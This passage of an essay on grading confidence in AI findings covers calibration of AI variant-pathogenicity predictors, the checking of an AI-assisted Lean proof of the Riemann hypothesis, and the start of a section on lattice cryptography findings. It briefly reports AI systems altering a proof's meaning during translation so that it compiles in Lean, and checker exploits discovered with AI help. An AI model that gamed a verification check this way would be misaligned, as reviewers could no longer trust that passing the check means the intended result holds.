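|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% | 1 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% | 4 |
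| Very strong | 350 | 97.5% | 8 |

Suppose that an AI tool's score for the heart variant counts as moderate evidence of harm:

1/9 × 4.33 = 0.48, or a probability of 32%.

The laboratory then tests the man's parents and finds that neither carries the variant, which is strong evidence:

0.48 × 18.7 = 9, or a probability of 90%.

The variant is now classified as likely pathogenic. Without the AI prediction, its probability of being pathogenic would have been 68%. If the prediction had counted only as supporting evidence, as in 2015, it would have earned one point instead of two. The probability would then have been 81%, and the variant would have stayed in the uncertain class.

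Sixteen of the 18 combinations in the 2015 rules fitted this scheme. In one exception, the rules classed a variant with two strong items of evidence as "pathogenic", although its calculated probability was 97.5%, below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required for that class. In the other, the rules classed a variant with one very strong and one moderate item as only "likely pathogenic", although its calculated probability was 99.4%. The fit is impressive because the committee wrote the rules without considering Bayes' theorem.

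But it shows only that the rules are consistent with one another. Tavtigian and colleagues chose 10% and 350 because those figures reproduce the committee's judgements. With a ratio of 350, any starting probability from 10 to 32% would have worked. They do give some independent support for 10%, which is that a laboratory testing a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants, one of which is the cause. The starting probability would be much lower for a healthy person who has their whole genome sequenced out of curiosity. If it were 1%, the evidence that brought the heart variant to 90% would bring this person's variant to only 45%.

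### Calibrating the prediction tools

The next step was to find out which AI scores deserve which strength. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that issues guidance on classifying variants, gave this job to a working group. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, examined 13 tools using three sets of missense variants:

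- For setting the thresholds, they took 11,834 variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories post their classifications. They left out uncertain and disputed variants, and those they knew the tools had been trained on.
- To represent what a laboratory might come across in the general population, they took 363,894 rare variants from gnomAD, a large collection of people's DNA sequences.
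- For testing the thresholds afterwards, they took 9,114 variants that had entered ClinVar during the following year.

They estimated that 4.41% of the gnomAD variants were harmful, and used this as the starting probability instead of 10%. Reaching 90% from a lower starting probability takes more evidence, so the ratios rose to 2.41 for supporting, 5.79 for moderate, 33.5 for strong and 1,124 for very strong. One moderate and one strong item together still lead to 90%. If the true starting probability in a clinic is nearer 10%, these thresholds require more evidence than necessary.

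To grade a score, Pejaver and colleagues looked at the known variants with scores close to it. For example, a set might have equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants, and 90 of the 100 variants scoring around 0.80 on some tool might be harmful. The likelihood ratio at that score would be 9, which is moderate evidence. A new variant with that score would have only a 29% probability of being harmful, because harmful variants are much rarer in the population than in the set.

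They repeated this for every score. They set the threshold for "moderate" at the lowest score where a cautious estimate of the ratio was at least 5.79 at that score and all higher ones. The cautious estimate was the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, which they calculated by resampling the data 10,000 times.

Calculating one ratio for all scores above a cut-off would have been simpler, but it can badly mislead. Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless variants. It scores 60 harmful and 40 harmless variants between 0.7 and 0.8, and 540 harmful and 10 harmless variants above 0.8. The ratio for all scores above 0.7 is 600 to 50, or 12, which looks like moderate evidence. But the ratio for scores between 0.7 and 0.8 is only 1.5, so a score of 0.75 is too weak to count as evidence.

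Four tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence of harm at their highest scores. None could provide "very strong" evidence of harm, though REVEL's lowest scores provided very strong evidence of harmlessness. Nearly every threshold held up on variants from the following year. For evidence of harm, the only exception was the moderate band of another tool, PhyloP, which fell marginally below the required ratio.

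The developers' recommended cut-offs did much worse. Many laboratories treated a score of 20 or more from the tool CADD as a sign of harm, but 65% of the gnomAD variants scored that high. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of exactly 20 is moderate evidence that a variant is harmless. Two other popular tools, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, also failed to provide even supporting evidence at their recommended cut-offs. Agreement among all three tools at those cut-offs did not help either, so the 2015 advice to look for agreement between several tools had given laboratories unjustified confidence.

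### AlphaMissense and other newer tools

There are now more than 400 tools for predicting the effects of variants. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, used the same method and data to calibrate three of the newer ones: AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind; ESM1b, a language model trained on protein sequences instead of text; and VARITY_R.

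The table shows where a score starts to count as evidence of harm at each strength, for these three tools and the four best older ones. For ESM1b, unlike the other tools, lower scores mean more harm.

| Tool | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.990 |
| ESM1b | −10.7 | −12.2 | −24.0 |
| VARITY_R | 0.675 | 0.842 | 0.965 |
| REVEL | 0.644 | 0.773 | 0.932 |
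| BayesDel | 0.130 | 0.270 | 0.500 |
| MutPred2 | 0.737 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| VEST4 | 0.764 | 0.861 | 0.965 |

All seven tools can also provide at least moderate evidence that a variant is harmless. AlphaMissense scores of 0.099 or lower meet that standard, while scores between 0.170 and 0.791 do not count as evidence either way.

AlphaMissense's developers had set their own cut-off for harm at 0.564, well inside that neutral range. They also announced that the model classed 32% of all missense variants as "likely pathogenic". Bergquist and colleagues object that clinicians use this phrase for a conclusion drawn from several kinds of evidence. At the calibrated thresholds, AlphaMissense gave evidence of harm, of any strength, for only 12.5% of the gnomAD variants.

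The newer tools were at best modestly better than the older ones. ESM1b's "strong" grade is mostly theoretical, because it requires a score of −24 or lower and no variant in the test set scored that low. A fourth tool, EVE, seemed to reach moderate strength, but it had no scores for about half of the harmless variants, and the genes without scores had an unusual mix of harmful and harmless variants. Bergquist and colleagues therefore declined to recommend any thresholds for EVE. This is close to an auditor's disclaimer, because they withheld judgment without evidence that the tool was bad.

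Nobody can say exactly why AlphaMissense gives a certain variant 0.93 rather than 0.60, but geneticists can grade its scores without knowing. Each grade applies to a band of scores and depends on how often known variants in that band proved harmful. An auditor who could not follow the central step of a calculation would probably refuse to give an opinion. Geneticists can give one because they have a large set of known answers to check the scores against, which many other AI findings lack.

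### Safeguards against counting too much

Pejaver and colleagues recommend that a laboratory choose one tool before it sees any scores, and preferably before it sees the other evidence, and use that tool consistently. Tools can give different results for the same variant, so a geneticist who suspects a variant is harmful and is free to consult several will often find one that supports the suspicion. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports on 3,550 variants for which other tools had provided evidence of harm. AlphaMissense classified 80% of them as harmful, 12% as benign and the rest as uncertain.

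The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that 40% of harmful variants and 2% of harmless ones get a "strong" score from any given tool, which is a ratio of 20. If a laboratory consults seven such tools and reports the highest grade, 97% of harmful variants will get at least one "strong", but so will 13% of harmless ones. The ratio falls to about 7, so the laboratory is reporting moderate evidence as strong. (This assumes that the tools make independent errors. Real tools overlap, so the damage would be smaller.)

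A second rule limits what AI can add to evidence that it has probably already used. Geneticists count a variant's location in a critical part of a protein as moderate evidence of harm. AI tools also detect these parts, because they tend to stay the same across species. Without a limit, a strong AI score and a critical location would total six points, or 90%, and the variant would be classed as likely pathogenic with no evidence from any patient. Pejaver and colleagues cap the two together at "strong", or four points, which leaves the variant at 68%, in the uncertain class. The size of this cap is a matter of judgement, and they say further analysis is needed to find the right limit.

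A variant's absence from the general population is separate evidence, so they recommend prediction tools that don't use population frequency directly. Laboratories can then count both the absence and the tool's prediction in full.

AI evidence also can't settle a classification alone under these rules, since even a strong score raises the probability that a variant causes disease to only 68%. Some geneticists still worried that the new thresholds would produce too many strong scores, but the number seems manageable. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant with a strong score per person in genes linked to disease, and a range of zero to four.

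People do not always follow these rules. In a talk for geneticists, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, Laner (2026) reviewed a series of faulty classifications. In one, somebody called a variant likely pathogenic on evidence worth at most two points, when the class requires six. Others counted the same evidence twice. Laner advises geneticists to start by assuming that a variant is harmless and then try to prove themselves wrong, because people looking for the cause of a disease tend to find one.

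### Objections to the calibration

A tool may have been trained on the same variants used to set its thresholds. If so, it will predict those variants well, and the thresholds will be too generous for new ones. Pejaver and colleagues removed the training variants they could identify, including those used to train the older tools that REVEL and BayesDel combine. Of the newer tools, only VARITY_R was trained directly on ClinVar, and its published score for each variant comes from a version of the model that was not trained on that variant.

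This deals with the obvious overlap but leaves a less visible one. Laboratories may have classified some ClinVar variants as harmful partly because a prediction tool scored them as harmful. When the tool later predicts the classification correctly, the match is partly circular. The 2015 rules limited the problem by letting a prediction count only as supporting evidence, but one supporting item can still change the classification of a borderline variant. The problem will get worse now that predictions can count as strong evidence, unless laboratories record which tool and score they used. Pejaver and colleagues ask for ClinVar to collect this information.

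A different objection is that thresholds based on nearly 2,000 genes may be wrong for any one of them. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* studied a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. AlphaMissense worked well for BRCA1 with cut-offs of 0.75 for harm and 0.65 for harmlessness. Variants scoring 0.75 or more had an average ratio of about 7, which is moderate evidence. Under the general thresholds, a BRCA1 variant scoring 0.76 gets no points, and one scoring 0.60 gets no credit for probably being harmless.

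The general thresholds are too cautious in this example, but they could be too generous in another gene. Calibrating each gene separately would fix this, and ClinGen's expert panels for particular genes may already set their own thresholds. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* develops a method for choosing gene-specific thresholds for AlphaMissense, REVEL and MutPred2, and tests how they would change the classifications of ClinGen's panels. However, separate calibration requires many variants with known status, and the genes where doctors most need help from AI often have the fewest such variants.

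I find the objection about poorly studied populations the hardest to answer. One of the population databases that Richards and colleagues listed in 2015 covered only people of European and African American ancestry. A harmless variant that is common in a population the databases barely cover will look rare, so laboratories will treat it as a possible cause of disease. Patients from that population will then have more harmless variants on their lists of candidates, which lowers the probability that any one candidate is the cause. If the starting probability were 2% instead of 4.41%, a strong AI score would raise it to 41% instead of 61%.

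AI tools may make this worse or better. AlphaMissense was trained partly on gnomAD, with variants found there treated as a stand-in for harmless ones, so it may have learned less about populations that gnomAD covers thinly. But the recommended tools don't use a variant's frequency directly, and how well a protein tolerates a change should not depend much on the ancestry of the person carrying it. So the likelihood ratio could be roughly right for everyone even where the starting probability is wrong. A wrong starting probability is hard to correct, though, because the points system has the 10% figure built in. Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be unrepresentative, and reporting calibration results separately by ancestry would show how much this matters.

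### The revised standard in 2026

ACMG and its partners have been working on version 4.0, a replacement for the 2015 standard. It was expected in 2024, according to *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, notes by ELLA, a team that makes software for classifying variants. In spring 2026 it was still a draft. ClinGen warns users that its trial calculator is not for clinical use, and Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026) still combined the calibrated AI thresholds with the 2015 rules in *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*.

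The draft adopts the points system that the 2015 group turned down. Laboratories add up the points for harm and subtract those for harmlessness:

| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 |
| Uncertain significance | 0 to 5 |
| Likely benign | −3 to −1 |
| Benign | −4 or less |

It also encourages laboratories to divide the uncertain class into low, middle and high, so that a variant with five points no longer looks the same as one with zero. Laboratories must still choose a prediction tool for each gene before they assess a variant. The draft data format, ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, extends caps to every group of related evidence and discards any points above the maximum.

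Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, had specialists classify 30 variants under the draft standards. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the specialists agreed on whether the variant was on the harmful side, on the harmless side or uncertain.

Two of the test cases relied only on predictive data. In one, the variant got eight points and all 25 specialists reached "likely pathogenic", though 8% of them disagreed with that result. Some of the eight points may have come from known variants nearby, which the draft also takes into account. In 2015, by contrast, predictions could count as no more than supporting evidence.

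In the other case, the variant got minus one point, and all 26 specialists reached "likely benign", but 42% of them thought this class was wrong. Just as many rejected the same class for a variant whose single point came from population data, so they were probably not objecting to the use of AI. One point towards harmlessness lowers the chance of harm from the starting 10% to about 5%, which is low enough for "likely benign". But most of that reassurance came from the low starting probability, and many of the specialists evidently wanted more evidence before endorsing the class.

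## Two verdicts on the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike clinical geneticists, mathematicians in late 2026 had no large set of known answers to test AI proofs of famous problems against. But they could check the finding itself far more thoroughly than a geneticist can check a score, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet shared a written paper.

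The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The inputs it turns into zero determine how far the count of prime numbers departs from its overall trend. The hypothesis is that all of these inputs have a real part of one half, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann thought this "very likely" in 1859 but left it unproved, as Claude recounted in an August 2026 paper.

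Two bodies soon published verdicts on the proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but wrote that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The two bodies were grading different things, so their verdicts are not a high grade and a cautious grade for the same claim.

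### Where the four criteria came from

The Lean and Mathlib communities work on Lean and on Mathlib, its main mathematics library, which human experts check. In their statement, they certify that Alpöge's proof meets four criteria: the hypothesis is stated correctly, the code compiles, the code proves the hypothesis as stated, and the proof is valid.

They took the criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a Xena Project blog post of 12 November 2026. It came out eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have tailored the criteria to this proof. Geneticists get the same protection when they choose a prediction tool before seeing any scores.

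The post responded to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October. About 45% came with some Lean code. By the time of the post, three papers, all without Lean code, had been withdrawn over a sign error. The Xena Project rejects both the view that papers with code must be right and the view that a recent bug in Lean makes the code mean very little. It sets out four questions to ask first, especially if an AI system wrote the code. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

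The post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, nearer 40% of the total than 45%. For about 38 of them, or more than one in eight, it was already clear that the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

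### What each criterion excludes

The criterion of a correct statement excludes code that proves something other than what readers think it proves. The Xena Project's example is Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The post gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance but omits the condition that a, b and c are positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be well-formed.

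Nobody could prove that version, but a slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody wrote in Lean that every such number is the sum of two positive whole numbers, at least one of which is prime, the proof would take one line, because every such number is 2 plus a positive whole number (100 is 2 + 98). Lean would accept this proof, and the author could announce that a computer had verified "Goldbach's conjecture". People have to judge whether the statement is the intended one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish only that somebody has proved the statement as written.

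It is fairly easy to judge whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Once the zeta function is defined, Mathlib's version takes one line: if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described this work, so experts could examine the statement before there was a proof it could have been adjusted to fit.

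Other theorems are much harder to state. The Xena Project mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. It also describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions were right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof is weaker evidence than having experts read the definitions.

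Requiring the code to compile rules out broken or incomplete code, and results that only their producer can reproduce. This requirement can be hard to meet in practice. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the work until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported compiling the code and obtaining the same exported file. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors.

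Requiring the code to prove the correct statement rules out a different theorem under the right name. Lean lets programmers redefine notation and terms, so a dishonest programmer could write a file that displays the words "Riemann hypothesis" but proves something trivial. A proof could also depend on an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who added the axiom "all nontrivial zeros have real part ½" could prove the hypothesis immediately.

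To rule this out, the communities wrote the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the two matched exactly. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The last criterion, a valid proof, rules out errors in the checking software. By July 2026, it had become the criterion that worried experts most.

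### The bugs of 2026 and the verified checkers

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every proof. A bug in the kernel may let somebody "prove" a false statement. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few serious bugs of this kind over many years. Then AI models became very good at finding them. A bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to an emergency release on 22 July, *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

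Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

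Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect that part, but the old copy had an unrelated gap, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. The false proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the kernel ignored. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

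The episode showed a limit to how much a second checker helps. If two checkers each miss one false proof in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But this assumes that errors occur by chance. Somebody who designs a false proof to exploit flaws in both checkers can get it past them, and AI models make those flaws easier to find. The Lean manual therefore puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. That may be overcautious so far, since Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

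Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof system, took a gloomier view. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to a counterexample. A researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI model to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the model found. These errors came from a deliberate search, not from a proof somebody was relying on, but they are good evidence that a second checker helps if users keep it up to date.

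The more ambitious response was to prove that a checker could not make such mistakes. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs depend on different underlying software, so the same bug is very unlikely to affect both. Lean included both checkers by mid-October, about five weeks before the Riemann proof.

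On the day of Alpöge's announcement, con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes and nanoda accepted it in about 28. Another checker, lean4lean, needed more computing steps than its usual limit for five of the 175,187 parts but then accepted them all. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support one of the definitions in the proof, so they gave no result. Sutherland recorded this as "not a rejection". Auditors make the same distinction between a disclaimer and an adverse opinion. By the next day, the communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had verified the proof.

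Two features of this checking might worry an auditor. Con-leche exists partly to catch mistakes in the official Lean kernel, yet that kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. Claude also wrote con-leche and helped to find the Riemann proof, and an AI system shouldn't normally review its own work. Both problems would be serious if con-leche were the only checker, but people outside Anthropic developed nanoda and lean4lean. A false proof would pass only if bugs affected all of these programs in compatible ways.

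### What "full confidence" covers

Going from a first announcement to full confidence in a day sounds rash. In the terms of the first section, though, the checks have an extremely high likelihood ratio. Suppose a sceptic gave a newly announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis one chance in 1,000 of being right, and thought that one false proof in a million would meet all four criteria. If a correct proof always meets them, the calculation is:

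1/999 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,001, or a probability of 99.9%.

The figures are invented, and nobody has counted enough false proofs to measure the real failure rate. The verified checkers probably make it much lower than one in a million. How long the checking took matters little here because the computers examined every step rather than a sample.

"Full confidence" is a rather vague grade. Without a probability, nobody can measure the communities' calibration, and another body might use the same words for much weaker evidence. The communities also stand to benefit somewhat if formal proofs succeed. They make up for much of this by explaining the basis for their verdict unusually well. A sceptic can download the exported proof and rerun the checks on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the communities. Few users of an audit opinion or a medical guideline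 could check it in a similar way.

The statement does not list its remaining assumptions. The Lean Language Reference gives such a list for the strictest checks it recommends: Lean's logic is sound, the comparison tool works, the protected environment for running untrusted code is secure, no single bug affects all the checkers, and people have stated the theorem correctly. The verified checkers have since reduced the doubt about the logic to doubt about set theory, on which nearly all other mathematics also depends. The communities could easily have included a short list of this kind.

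The grade also covers only the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine AI translations of written proofs into Lean. The AI system can change the meaning to get a version that compiles, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof is right. They report that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular translation.

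Alpöge's code had no accompanying paper that it could contradict, so this criticism doesn't affect the claim that the hypothesis is true. It will matter once mathematicians start writing readable versions. If somebody publishes a 400-page account in 2028, the communities' full confidence won't automatically extend to it, and referees will have to check it in the ordinary way.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

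A readable account is what the Clay Mathematics Institute needs before it can award the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets these conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish the solution.
- At least two years must pass after publication, while mathematicians examine the solution.
- The solution must achieve general acceptance among mathematicians around the world. As evidence, the institute may consider publications, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise it.
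- If the institute then thinks that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. It makes the final decision after the committee reports.

If a journal published the proof in the middle of 2027, the institute could not award the prize before the middle of 2029. That date looks optimistic because the proof is 250,000 pages long. A referee who read 20 pages an hour for 40 hours a week would need about six years to read it, so somebody will have to find a much shorter version first.

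The rules allow a partial judgement. The institute can relax its requirements for a suitable publication if experts advise that a published solution is "likely to be correct". A modest grade of confidence is enough for this step because the step only lets the evaluation begin. The standard for paying the $1 million is much higher.

The institute may also give no prize if it cannot decide whether a solution is correct, who deserves the credit or whether an award is appropriate. It can reconsider a negative decision if new information appears, but only after another two years. Failing to reach a decision resembles an auditor's disclaimer, except that an auditor must publish the reason for a disclaimer, while the institute keeps its deliberations confidential and gives solvers no explanation. The public might therefore never learn whether the institute found an error, could not check the proof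 or could not agree on who should get the money. Credit could be hard to assign for a proof that a mathematician found with an AI model.

In its December statement, the Clay Mathematics Institute says that the rules rest on two principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The rules themselves mention acceptance but not understanding. Until recently this made little difference, because experts normally accepted a proof by coming to understand it. But most mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within weeks because they trust the checkers, even though nobody could explain why the result is true. A strict reader of the rules might call that general acceptance. The institute evidently wants more, and its view will prevail because the rules leave the matter to its sole discretion.

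### Correctness and understanding

The table sets the two verdicts side by side.

| | Lean and Mathlib communities | Clay Mathematics Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the body grades | Whether the proof is correct | Whether mathematicians understand and accept it |
| Main evidence | Complete checks by several programs | Publications, discussion and expert opinion |
| Time needed | One day | At least two years after publication |
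| Verdict so far | Full confidence | No decision yet |

The institute stated no level of confidence that the proof is correct, which is different from stating a low one. Its rules forbid anyone affiliated with it to recognise a solution's status on request. A newspaper that reported "experts divided over the Riemann proof" based on these statements would be wrong.

A proof can also do well on understanding and badly on correctness. Suppose a mathematician writes a clear 40-page argument that gives experts a new way to think about prime numbers, but one step on page 31 has a gap that nobody can close. The communities could not certify it, because a single missing step makes a Lean proof incomplete. Other mathematicians might still learn more from it than from 17 million lines of correct code.

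Which grade matters depends on what the reader wants to do. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it always gives the right answer if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code also proves that version. A programmer who uses Miller's test needs to know only that the generalised hypothesis is true, so the communities' verdict is enough. A mathematician who hopes to extend the proof to related functions needs its ideas, so the institute's question matters more.

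### Objections to the proof

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the proof almost at once. It doubted the proof's certainty and argued that no human could reasonably claim to understand it or be responsible for it. It accused AI companies of valuing technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding, and of using famous problems for publicity. It also warned that these companies now control tools that give them dangerous power over science and society, and called for democratic oversight.

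The four criteria are a good reply to the association's doubts about certainty. Its caution was understandable when it wrote its statement, on the day of the announcement and before the communities had published their results, but it is harder to defend now. If "full certainty" means that no error is conceivable, no long human proof qualifies either. If it means the certainty mathematicians ordinarily expect of a published theorem, the Riemann proof has far surpassed it.

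The criteria only partly address the complaint about responsibility. The communities wrote "we hereby certify", which puts their reputation behind the proof's correctness, but nobody has taken responsibility for explaining the proof, and perhaps nobody can yet. The criteria don't address the power of AI companies at all. It is some comfort that outsiders could check Anthropic's result with free software, but the proof's correctness has no bearing on who ought to control the system that found it.

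The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a more theoretical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof. Their best argument is about trust. A traditional proof gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves. With the Riemann proof, a mathematician can only learn that certain programs accepted it.

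The contrast is weaker in practice. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians routinely take results outside their specialities on trust, and ordinary written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checks on the Riemann proof and doesn't need to take the communities' word for it. That person still has to trust the software, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows why this matters. But several independent programs, two of them with proofs of their reliability, seem at least as trustworthy as two tired referees.

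Their objection about understanding stands. Running con-leche for three minutes teaches a mathematician nothing about prime numbers. Whether Alpöge's code still counts as a "proof" is mainly a question about the word. If a proof must be intelligible, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet have a proof of it. A graded statement can avoid this argument by giving two verdicts: the theorem is true (full confidence), and nobody can yet explain why. "Empty triumph" seems too harsh for a result that establishes the conclusion of every theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...".

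### The Kepler referees' "99% certain"

The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture answered these questions with a single number when they said they were "99% certain". They had studied the written argument for years and understood its strategy. Their remaining doubt came largely from calculations too long to check by hand.

The number was a reasonable summary, but two separate judgements would have been more useful. The referees could have said how confident they were in the written argument, and that they had no independent check of the calculations. Readers would then have known that more refereeing would achieve little and that a computer needed to check the parts that people couldn't. Hales reached that conclusion, and his team finished the formal proof in 2014, using proof systems older than Lean.

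The formal proof confirmed the referees' verdict, but one success is little evidence of good calibration, since a referee who had said "70%" would have been right too. It would take several hundred such verdicts to tell whether a panel that says "99%" is right 99% of the time or closer to 97%, and there are too few disputed proofs of this importance for any panel to build up that record. The Lean and Mathlib communities are in a better position, because programmers can test a checker on as many deliberately false proofs as they like.

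The two cases also happened in opposite orders. Mathematicians had a written proof of the Kepler conjecture for well over a decade before a computer had checked all of it. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, but mathematicians have only begun to work out what the proof means.

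## The cryptographers' panel on Anthropic's lattice findings

A complete computer check settled whether the Riemann proof was correct, which was what most people wanted to know. Anthropic's findings on encryption also came with machine-checked proofs, but governments and companies mainly wanted to know whether their data was safe and would stay safe, which no program can check. The Cryptography Incident Review Group gave a partial answer on 30 November 2026, without using a formal scale. Anthropic had shared the work with several of the group's members two weeks earlier.

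### What the findings claimed

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The leading kind relies on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker would have to solve problems about the grid that seem too hard for any computer.

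The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two such systems. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign software and certificates. According to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. Signal and iMessage also use it. Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make them efficient but may also help an attacker. Systems that use unstructured lattices, which lack these patterns, are slower.

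Anthropic claimed to have found a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems and reported other results that support unstructured lattices. The attack beats older ones only on lattices far larger than those in use. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose that the old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size | Old attack | New attack |
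|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁶⁹⁰ steps |

At size 256, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, the new attack is far too slow to be practical. At 4,096 it is the faster of the two attacks, though nobody could carry out either. The new attack matters to theorists because the last row shows that making the lattice larger adds much less security than they had thought.

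### Sorting the panel's commitments

The panel's statement is about a page long, and its sentences commit the panel to very different degrees.

| Commitment | Content |
|---|---|
| Attributed to Anthropic | There is a faster quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. Anthropic found no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. |
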